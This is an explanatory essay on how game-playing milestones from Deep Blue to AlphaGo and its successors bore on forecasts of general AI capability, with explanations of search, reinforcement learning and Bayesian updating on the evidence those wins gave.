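# How well superhuman game results have predicted general AI capability and dangerous planning

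## What can a win at a game tell us about an AI system?

Games have served as tests of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. A game has fixed rules and an undisputed result, and the popular ones have a human champion to measure a program against. The engineer Alex Bernstein wrote the first complete chess program in 1957, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine that beat the world chess champion forty years later. Programs have since won at Go, poker and several video games, and each time people have asked what the result meant for AI outside the game.

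Here, a game milestone is a publicly recorded first, such as Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion. Six milestones come up repeatedly. After Deep Blue came AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for Go, in which two players surround territory with stones. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports its match game by game. Two poker programs followed. *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* (Sandholm, 2017) announces the victory of Libratus, a two-player program, and *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) explains how it worked. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) covers their six-player program, Pluribus, and Carnegie Mellon University describes the contests it won. The other two programs played video games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) presents OpenAI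 Five, which played Dota 2, a battle between two teams of five. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) covers a program for StarCraft II, in which players build and command armies in real time.

| Program | Date | Game | What it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | May 1997 | Chess | Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 3.5–2.5 |
| AlphaGo | March 2016 | Go | Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the era, 4–1 |
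| Libratus | January 2017 | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Four top professionals, over 120,000 hands |
| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | Dota 2 | OG, the reigning world champion team, 2–0 |
| Pluribus | July 2019 | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Thirteen professionals, five at a time, over 10,000 hands |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | StarCraft II | 99.8% of active players, by ranking on the official server |

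### How the programs work

Tree search chooses a move by working through possible continuations and judging the positions they lead to. Suppose a chess program is choosing between a knight move and a pawn move. After the knight move, one reply leaves the program three points ahead and another leaves it five points behind. After the pawn move, the replies leave it one point ahead or level. A competent opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so the knight move is worth −5 and the pawn move 0, and the program moves the pawn. Real programs look further ahead, stop at some depth, and use a formula to estimate which side is better off at that point.

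The number of possible lines of play grows very quickly as a program looks further ahead. Berner and colleagues give about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead, two for each side, produces about 1.5 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million chess positions a second. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted in training. The networks evaluated positions and selected moves (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

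Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards, so that actions that led to success become more likely. An early example was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992. If one way of blocking the opponent tends to come before a win, training makes the program block that way more often, though nobody has told it why blocking is good. People still decide what earns a reward. The OpenAI team rewarded its Dota program for winning and also for intermediate steps such as collecting resources, which the team chose based on its knowledge of the game.

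Game-playing systems usually train by self-play, which means playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Pluribus began by playing at random and improved without any human games. AlphaStar first imitated human players, which was enough to beat 84% of them, and then trained against other versions of itself. Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a program that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. OpenAI Five guarded against this by playing a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself.

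In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board. Poker is a game of imperfect information, meaning that a player cannot see some of the facts, such as an opponent's cards. Ordinary tree search fails in such games, as Brown and Sandholm show with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses in secret and the other then responds. If the second player picks each option a third of the time, a first player using tree search will calculate that rock, paper and scissors all have an expected value of zero, and so may as well always play rock. An opponent who notices will switch to paper and win every time. The value of a move therefore depends on how often the player makes it, which is also why good poker players bluff only some of the time.

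Today's best-known AI systems are language models, which work differently from all six programs. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and often on images and code. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris" as the next word. People can use the same model for many tasks, such as continuing a half-written computer program or translating a letter into Spanish, whereas a chess program like Deep Blue only outputs chess moves.

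### Superhuman play, general capability and risk-relevant planning

Writers use "superhuman" loosely. Here it means reliably better than the best human players under stated match conditions, and several milestones do not clearly meet that definition. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a single game, with two wins, one loss and three draws. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota's 117 characters, and neither side could use certain items. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, but some people still ranked above it.

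OpenAI later tested its program's reliability by opening it to the public for four days, and the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, which were counted as wins, but the win rate is still about 99% without them.

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define "superhuman" more strictly, as outperforming all humans. They place Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level lower, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They reserve the top level for later programs such as AlphaZero, which learned both chess and Go, and the chess engine Stockfish.

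Morris and colleagues also separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. The second matters more here, because general capability is competence across many unlike tasks, including tasks the system was not built or specially trained for. They put every game program in the "narrow" column of their chart, however well it plays, and the chatbots of 2023 in the "general" column at the lowest level of skill. Some researchers had already argued that such chatbots were general intelligences because they could do so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues answered that a general intelligence must also perform reliably. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews work by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to the two columns and propose five degrees of generality.

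A more formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle specify, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can compute the score exactly, so *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a rough guide. Perfect chess adds very little to such an average. The paper accordingly does not count AlphaGo as a general superintelligence, because it is superhuman in only one domain.

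Danger depends on a separate factor, risk-relevant planning, which means choosing and carrying out many steps towards a goal in an open setting where success could cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) includes long-horizon planning in a list of dangerous capabilities. A model with this capability can make plans with many interdependent steps, in many domains, and adjust them when obstacles or adversaries appear. It can also do this in new settings without much trial and error. A game of Dota takes OpenAI Five about 20,000 steps against a live adversary, but the program prepared for it with 180 days of trial and error in that one game.

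How much power a task grants matters too. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which "grant significant power in today's world", and that also plan as agents and have strategic awareness. Chess is not such a task, though hacking might be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that how far ahead a system can plan is also worth watching, because any plan to take control of humanity would presumably be complex and slow, and a system that could not plan far ahead could not carry it out.

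### Four claims that a win can support

Someone who draws a broader conclusion from an AI system's win at a game may be making any of four claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

The claim about the system is that the winning program must itself have broad intelligence. Kasparov came close to making it when he said he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect". The inference works tolerably well for people, since a chess champion can also hold a conversation and find the way home. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such intuitions go badly wrong for AI, because a machine may lack the mental processes that connect one skill to another in a person. In the paper's example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly failed at a task involving chess endgames. It was superb at programming and had chess software that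 could have checked whether its positions were valid, but it did not change its approach. The claim would be better supported if the winning program did well at very different tasks without its makers rebuilding it. If it fails when the rules change slightly, or cannot take on another task at all, that counts against the claim.

A more modest claim, which builders often make, is that the winning method will also work on problems outside the game. Brown and Sandholm wrote that the techniques in Libratus were not specific to poker, and they named negotiation, finance and cybersecurity among the settings where people must act while some information is hidden. DeepMind expected AlphaStar's methods to apply to many other domains. Good evidence for the claim would be the same method, with few changes, solving a problem that people already cared about. The evidence would be stronger if the problem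 had neither exact rules nor a fast simulator, since games supply both. The claim would be weaker if the method succeeded for years only at other games, or if an unrelated method solved the practical problem first. The claim becomes too easy to satisfy if the method is described too broadly. "Learning from reward" describes many systems, and its success elsewhere does not show that every part of a particular poker program is useful outside poker.

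The timing of a win matters for the claim that AI as a whole is moving faster or slower than people thought. Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's victory came a decade earlier than many had predicted. If the whole field was ahead of expectations, achievements unrelated to Go should also have begun to arrive ahead of forecasts, whereas they should have kept to schedule if forecasters had misjudged only Go. An early win may also reflect how much a company chose to spend on one game. OpenAI Five trained over ten months, with as many as 1,536 graphics processors updating its network, while computing the core strategy of Pluribus would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Two wins in the same year can therefore be quite different evidence of what the field could afford to do next.

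Losses are informative too. The claim about failures is that a fault seen in a game-playing system will recur in more general systems. AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee Sedol after he found a brilliant move and the program replied with a mistake. Twenty-nine public teams beat OpenAI Five a total of 42 times. Berner and colleagues held that public trial because machine-learning systems often behave poorly in unexpected situations, and one match against champions could not show whether theirs did. The claim is stronger if general models fail in the same way and for the same reason, and weaker if broader training removes the fault or the fault depends on some peculiarity of the game. Superficial resemblance is weak evidence, because almost any two systems make mistakes that look alike when described in general enough terms.

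### How far a win should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of evidence. It is how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To use it, one turns a probability into odds and multiplies:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

An observer might give a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that broad machine capability is near, and think that if it is, a program has a 90% chance of winning a certain game by a certain date. If a program then wins, how much the observer should raise the 10% estimate depends on the chance, which people tend to leave out, that a program would have won even if broad capability were not near, by a narrow method good for that game and little else.

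If the chance of a win when broad capability is not near was 60%, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. In a thousand possible worlds, broad capability is near in 100, and 90 of those have a win. It is not near in the other 900, and 540 of those have a win. Broad capability is therefore near in only 90 of the 630 worlds with a win.

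If a narrow method instead had only a 10% chance of winning, the ratio would be 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. The win would then make the odds even, raising the estimate from 10% to 50%. The match and the score are the same in both cases, and the estimates differ only because of how likely the game is to be won without general ability. If the narrow method had a 90% chance, the ratio would be 1, and the win should not change the observer's estimate.

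The figures are invented, but they show that in the 60% case a failure would have been more informative than the win. It would have cut the estimate from 10% to under 3%, because the system should seldom fail if broad capability is near. The observer may also have to revise the probability of a win without broad capability after learning how the system won. Someone who thought that only a general intellect could play champion chess would have to raise that probability on learning that the winner examined 200 million positions a second, because a narrow method was enough.

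Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several wins is valid only if each win is fresh evidence. Six such wins with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to about 11, which would raise an observer's probability that broad capability is near from 10% to 56%. But if the same narrow techniques lie behind several of the wins, then after the first win the next was likely whether or not broad capability was near, and its ratio falls back towards 1.

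## What did people expect of a machine that could beat the chess champion?

Many early AI researchers thought that a machine would need something like human intelligence to play championship chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had built one of the first chess programs, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence". They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), people had long treated chess as the summit of abstract reasoning, and computer companies looked for chess players when hiring programmers.

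Newell, Shaw and Simon required the machine to make good moves for the right reasons, and they valued a chess program only as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". The mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, was more guarded. He hoped that chess would act as a "wedge" for attacking more significant problems. He also saw that people could respond to a strong chess program either by admitting that machines think or by narrowing what they meant by thinking.

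### The forecasts

Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, is the text of a banquet speech Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. In it they made four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about programs. They also predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

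Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence Simon offered. One program could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A, another proved mathematical theorems, and a third designed small electric motors. Simon admitted there were still very few examples. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once, and Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) sums up his complaint as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

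The chess forecast was thirty years too early. By 1967, the best a program had done was beat one human player in an official tournament. A computer at Argonne National Laboratory proved a novel theorem in 1996, a few months before Deep Blue's win, so two of the four predicted events happened almost together, as Simon and Newell had expected. But they had expected both to come from a single growing understanding of how people solve problems. Instead, each came from a separate specialised program that couldn't do the other's job.

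In his email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought that any programs able to do so would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and that one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a task and look at it as a whole, that a program would need this ability to beat everyone, and that nobody could then confine it to chess.

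In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays. According to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), he considered that impossible.

### Why the inference seemed sound

People with higher cognitive ability tend to be better at chess, but the link is weaker than the game's reputation suggests. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala et al., 2016), a meta-analysis of 19 studies with about 1,800 participants, found an average correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in chess skill is associated with variation in cognitive ability.

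| Group | Correlation of chess skill with fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) |
|---|---|
| Young players | 0.32 |
| Adults | 0.11 |
| Players without a ranking | 0.32 |
| Ranked players | 0.14 |

ACSH's *Chess Success* reports that the correlation between chess skill and full-scale IQ was not statistically significant, which surprised the researchers. The link is weakest among strong players, the group most relevant to a world championship. Ability may still matter for reaching the top. Burgoyne suggested to Medical Xpress (2016) that strong players may all be fairly bright, which would leave little variation to measure. He compared them to the best basketball players, who are nearly all tall, so height hardly predicts scoring among them.

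Even if chess skill were much more strongly correlated with other abilities in people, a program's chess skill would be little evidence of its other abilities, because the two are unconnected unless its builders connect them.

People also had a better argument, that it seemed impossible to build a champion program by narrow methods. Shannon described two kinds of program. One would examine every line of play to a fixed depth, an approach usually called brute force. The other would use rules of thumb to pick a few promising lines, as people do. Looking ahead three moves for each player produces roughly a billion positions, so Shannon expected brute force to be slow and weak. If he was right, a champion program would need something like human judgement to select its moves, and its success would be strong evidence that someone had learned how to program such judgement.

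Evidence against this premise appeared early. In the 1960s a brute-force program from Moscow beat a selective program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in a nine-month match. By 1980 Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories with special chess circuits, could examine 160,000 positions a second, and it became the first computer to play at master level. As machines got faster, it became more likely that one with no general ability would beat the champion. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so as it rose, an eventual win became weaker evidence of broad intelligence.

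According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) recalls telling his students in 1996 that it would take many years. It took one year, and the winning machine's predecessor already existed when he made the prediction. Simon and Newell had earlier been too optimistic about chess by three decades.

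### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue had an opening book of about 4,000 positions that grandmasters had prepared. For other positions, it used tree search. It generated the legal moves, starting with captures because they are often the most important moves. The version that played in 1996 examined all moves to a depth of 12, counting each side's moves separately, and followed some lines further. A formula called an evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line, and those scores determined the move.

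Alpha-beta search saved chess programs most of the work of following lines of play. Suppose a program has already found that a pawn move leaves it level at worst, a value of 0. It then examines a knight move, and the first reply it checks would leave the program five points behind. The opponent could choose that reply, so the knight move is worth −5 or less. The program can reject the knight move without checking any other reply, and it will still choose the same move as if it had checked them all.

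Alpha-beta search skips the most lines of play when it tries the best moves first. Looking four moves ahead in chess produces about 1.5 million lines, but with perfect ordering the search has to evaluate only 2,449 of them. No real program orders its moves perfectly, but Deep Blue got some of this benefit by trying captures first.

A simple evaluation function gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. Deep Blue's function used up to 8,000 features. For example, it gave a rook extra points for controlling a column of squares, but fewer if an enemy pawn stood in the way, and fewer still if another piece defended that pawn. The IBM team set most of these features by hand with advice from grandmasters, and adjusted their weights when practice games went wrong.

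Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second came from hardware. It ran on 30 processors, each with 16 chips designed only for chess, and these 480 chips generated moves and scored positions in their circuits. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that the team emphasised speed at first. By the time of the Hot Chips slides on the design, speed was secondary to putting every evaluation term found in chess books on the chip and adding terms for every known weakness of chess computers. "Brute force" is therefore an incomplete description of Deep Blue, which also contained a great deal of human chess knowledge.

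Deep Blue's circuits generated chess moves and its 8,000 features described arrangements of chess pieces, so neither was any use outside chess. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, points out that Deep Blue could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality" and could not answer questions about the game, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

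Deep Blue's moves could still look like the product of broad understanding. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov describes how Deep Blue offered a pawn for no immediate return in the first game of the 1996 match. He thought it "a wonderful and extremely human move", one he would have made on instinct. Deep Blue had instead chosen it by calculating far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back.

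### How people changed their minds

Deep Blue won that first game in 1996, though Kasparov recovered to win the match. That one win changed Hofstadter's mind about chess. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* quoted him as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He put chess below music and literature, which he said required a soul.

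Hofstadter had taken the second of Shannon's two options. In his 1979 forecast, he had made a definite claim about how a champion program would have to work, and he gave up that claim when a program reached that level by another method. That seems the right response to the evidence, although he also named a new set of tasks that machines could not yet do, which can look like changing the test after a machine has passed it.

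Davis judged the forecast thoroughly disproved, but thought Hofstadter was right "in a deeper sense". Kasparov had won the 1996 match by stepping back from the games, working out where the machine was weak and changing his play, which is the ability Hofstadter had emphasised. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, gave Horgan a similar account in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*.

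The 1997 rematch weakens the argument for chess. Kasparov again played in a style meant to confuse computers, and won the first game with it. In the second game, Deep Blue declined a pawn that he had expected it to take, and he never recovered his confidence. In the sixth, he tried an opening he had not used since 1982, made a mistake on his seventh move, and resigned after Deep Blue's nineteenth. A human's ability to adapt was no longer enough to beat a machine that lacked it. Davis had allowed for this, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater creative powers in other areas. The IBM team had also adapted the machine after its 1996 defeat by redesigning its chips and evaluation function.

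Simon told the reporter in 1996 that he had not foreseen that brute force would bring computers level with people. He still took Shannon's first option and called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it combined calculation with some ability to discard useless moves. The philosopher John Searle replied that a machine that beats people at chess is no more important than a pocket calculator that beats them at addition.

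McDermott's view seems the most useful because it separates two objections that others ran together. Many commentators said that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it searched blindly. McDermott answered that blind search does not rule out intelligence, since any explanation of intelligence must eventually refer to small steps that are not intelligent, and the operations of single neurons would look just as blind. His view also implies that good chess does not establish intelligence, because Deep Blue's real shortcoming was its narrowness. It could not recognise a chess piece or hold a conversation about the game it had just won, so he called it "a little bit" intelligent.

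Deep Blue's builders claimed very little for it. Tan told Horgan after the 1996 match, "This chess project is not AI." Murray Campbell, another member of the team, said that playing chess had no bearing on whether computers can think. Some of the press claimed much more. The columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his article on the 1997 match "Be Afraid" and compared Deep Blue to an ape that had just straightened its back and made its first arrow. Ten years later, Hoekenga found that neither Krauthammer's fears nor Kasparov's idea of a computer playwright had come true.

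### What the chess work led to

IBM based its public case on the claim about the method. Tan described chess as part of a wider effort to learn how parallel processing, in which many processors share one problem, could solve complex problems, and a company spokeswoman called chess "the perfect model" for understanding the method and applying it elsewhere. Hoekenga does credit Deep Blue as a starting point for new supercomputing projects and for more work on other games such as Go. But the chess program had no successor at IBM. Kasparov (2010) recalls that the company had the publicity it wanted and quickly shut the project down, and that other chess projects around the world lost their sponsors.

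Researchers hoped that chess, as a simple and convenient case, would teach them widely applicable principles and not just lead to better hardware. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used to work out much of the theory of heredity. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, adopted the comparison but came to think that the field had wasted the opportunity. In a draft dedicated to Kronrod's memory, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had become a sport and a business. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), he wrote that it had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced a little science but mostly "very fast fruit flies".

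McCarthy complained that chess programs lacked three methods human players use. People ignore most moves, reject a move when a similar one has failed in a similar position, and divide the board into regions that they analyse partly separately. Early programs did the first two, but later programmers dropped both because fast machines won more games without them. He argued that on a board four times as wide, people would play almost as well because they would divide it up, while programs built on the principles of 1997 could no longer search deeply. Go already presented the same difficulty. It has up to 361 moves in a position, and Go programs were still weak when Deep Blue won, so Deep Blue's method had not carried over even to another board game.

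Chess research did produce useful techniques, including alpha-beta search, databases of solved endgames and ways of dividing one search among many processors. Some researchers also used chess as Kronrod had intended. McCarthy cites Barbara Liskov, who showed that what chess books teach about certain endgames is mostly how to tell whether one position improves on another, a kind of comparison he thought AI would need. McDermott expected progress in AI to come from many small improvements, and he counted game-tree search as one useful technique among others, such as those used in speech recognition. These arguments make Deep Blue a respectable piece of engineering, but they don't support the idea that a machine able to beat the chess champion would have reached the core of human intellect. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory.

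### Watson

In February 2011 IBM held a second public contest, in which its question-answering program, Watson, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one against many kinds of evidence, and pressed the buzzer only when its confidence was high enough. Playing *Jeopardy!* looked much closer to general ability than playing chess did, because the clues were in ordinary English, full of puns, and could be about almost anything. Within days IBM announced plans to bring the technology to medicine.

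Watson did poorly in medicine. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise doctors on treatment, then shelved it in 2016 before it entered clinical use. In 2018 reporters obtained internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from another Watson cancer product, which specialists had trained largely on invented patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business to an investment firm.

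The hospital's management of the project accounts for some of this. The Texas auditors criticised how it had bought and paid for the system, and gave no opinion on the science. But treating cancer also involves difficulties that a quiz could not test. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, usually already written down somewhere, and Watson's developers could practise on thousands of old clues whose answers they knew. A cancer patient's records may be incomplete or contradictory, specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and the results of treatment can take years to appear.

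## What did AlphaGo's victory show about the coming of general AI?

In the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. George Johnson, the New York Times journalist who quoted him, wrote that a win over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Johnson assumed, as Shannon had about chess, that fast search could not win, so a champion program would need something like human intuition.

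Johnson revisited both statements after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Hut told him, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." Johnson also withdrew his own claim. AlphaGo had acquired something like intuition from millions of recorded moves and games against itself, but only for Go.

### How surprising was the win?

By 2014 some well-known forecasts for computer Go had shortened to about a decade. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional, Norimoto Yoda, with a four-stone head start. When a reporter asked when a machine would win without a head start, Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been gaining about one amateur rank a year and wrote that at that rate they might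 beat the world champion in about a decade.

DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion. Hassabis said many researchers had expected a win over a top player to take another five or ten years, according to Science News' *Machine triumphs in strategy game*. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected that nobody had rigorously surveyed experts and that the press was quoting the most pessimistic ones. Michael Bowling, who had built a leading poker program, had told him a year earlier that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from the trend in Go programs' strength and arrived at 2015. In 2007, Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, had predicted it would take about ten years.

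| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Time until a program beats the best players | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | At least 81 years too late |
| Hsu | 2007 | About 10 years | One year too late |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 4 years | One year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | Maybe 10 years | Eight years too late |
| Bostrom | 2014 | About 10 years, on the existing trend | Eight years too late |
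| Bowling | 2015 | At most 5 years | Correct |

People who followed the research had good reason to expect a win soon. Alex Irpan (2016), who had spent two semesters studying the search method that Go programs used, called AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising". In December 2014 DeepMind had published a paper on a neural network that correctly predicted an expert's next move 55% of the time, without any search. The paper ended with a short section on combining the network with search, so the next step was public knowledge more than a year before the announcement. Coulom made his forecast before that paper appeared.

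Brundage thought AlphaGo might have come a few years ahead of the trend, and he attributed much of the difference to effort. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project and used far more hardware than any earlier Go program. One or two people worked on Facebook's rival program.

Just before the match with Lee Sedol, forecasts on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two websites that collect probability forecasts from the public, put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 64% and 65%. Anyone who shared these forecasts could learn only a limited amount from the win. When an event happens that an observer gave probability p, the observer's probability for any hypothesis can rise by a factor of at most 1/p. An observer who gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and gave a 10% chance that general AI was near, could raise that 10% to about 15% at most. If the observer had given AlphaGo a 20% chance, the win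 could have raised the 10% to as much as 50%.

Most of the surprise had come with the announcement in January. Before then, Metaculus forecasters had apparently put the chance of such a win in 2016 at about 20%. That low figure is weak evidence that they thought the win was far off, because the question covered only one year.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by occupying all the empty points next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* explains that a Go stone, unlike a chess piece, has little value by itself because its worth depends on whether the group around it will survive. Programmers never found a good formula for judging this.

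From about 2006 they avoided the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many random games from it. The program repeats four steps:

1. It starts at the current position and follows promising moves through the tree of positions it has already examined, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. It plays random legal moves for both sides from there until the game ends.
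3. It records the win or loss and updates the win rate of every position along the path.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

If random games end in a win 73% of the time after one move and 54% of the time after another, the first move looks better. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most wins rather than the highest win rate, because 7 wins out of 10 is much less reliable evidence than 65,000 out of 100,000.

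This method brought Go programs up to the level of strong amateurs. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group at the University of Alberta built one of them, told IEEE Spectrum in 2014 that it was plausible a program would soon beat the grandmasters, though ten years earlier he had not expected that in his lifetime. Before AlphaGo, top professionals could still give the best programs a three-stone head start and win, according to the University of Alberta.

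Random games waste most of their effort, since most legal moves are bad. AlphaGo used neural networks to direct the search. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability, and its value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In step 1, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest score:

score = average result so far + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is how many times the search has passed through the position, n is how many times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, explains the idea behind the rule in Patel's interview *Eric Jang*.

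Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. One move has averaged 0.60 over 80 tries and has a probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.60 plus a bonus of 0.06, or 0.66. Another has averaged 0.50 over 15 tries and has a probability of 0.4, so it scores 0.50 plus a bonus of 0.25, or 0.75. The program tries the second move next, despite its lower average, because it has tested that move much less. As a move gets more tries, its bonus shrinks and its score depends mainly on its average result.

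When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game, in which a smaller network picks the moves.

Irpan describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks in stages. The policy network spent three weeks learning to predict the moves of expert human players. It then improved through reinforcement learning, playing 1.28 million games against versions of itself in one day. Training the value network took another week.

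Before the day of self-play, the network predicted human moves barely better than the one from 2014. Afterward, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without using any search. The best earlier network, which had learned only from human games, had won 11%. Irpan thought this was the most exciting result in the paper because it meant that a program could keep learning after human examples had stopped helping.

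Silver and Hassabis (2016) reported in *AlphaGo* that, with search added, the program won 499 of 500 games against other programs. It beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games but only 3–2 in faster, informal ones. Brundage drew attention to the role of hardware. In DeepMind's tests, extra processors alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, on a scale where an 800-point lead means an expected score of about 99%. Some of the apparent leap in AI therefore came from using more machines.

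### What its successors did without

AlphaGo still relied on human games and some Go knowledge its programmers supplied. Over the next four years, DeepMind removed these dependencies one by one.

| Program | First published | What it no longer needed | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Human games, Go-specific features and random play-outs | 3 days | Beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100–0 |
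| AlphaZero | December 2017 | A design specific to Go | 4 hours to overtake Stockfish at chess | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses in a later match with Stockfish |
| MuZero | November 2019 | The rules of the game | 20 billion frames for Atari video games | Matched AlphaZero at Go and chess, and also learned 57 Atari games |

AlphaGo Zero used a single network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. It began by playing at random. At each position, the search looked ahead from the network's suggestions, so it usually chose a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next search better. In Patel's interview, Jang stresses that this lets the network learn from every move. A system that learns only from the final result has to work out which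 of its many moves contributed to that result.

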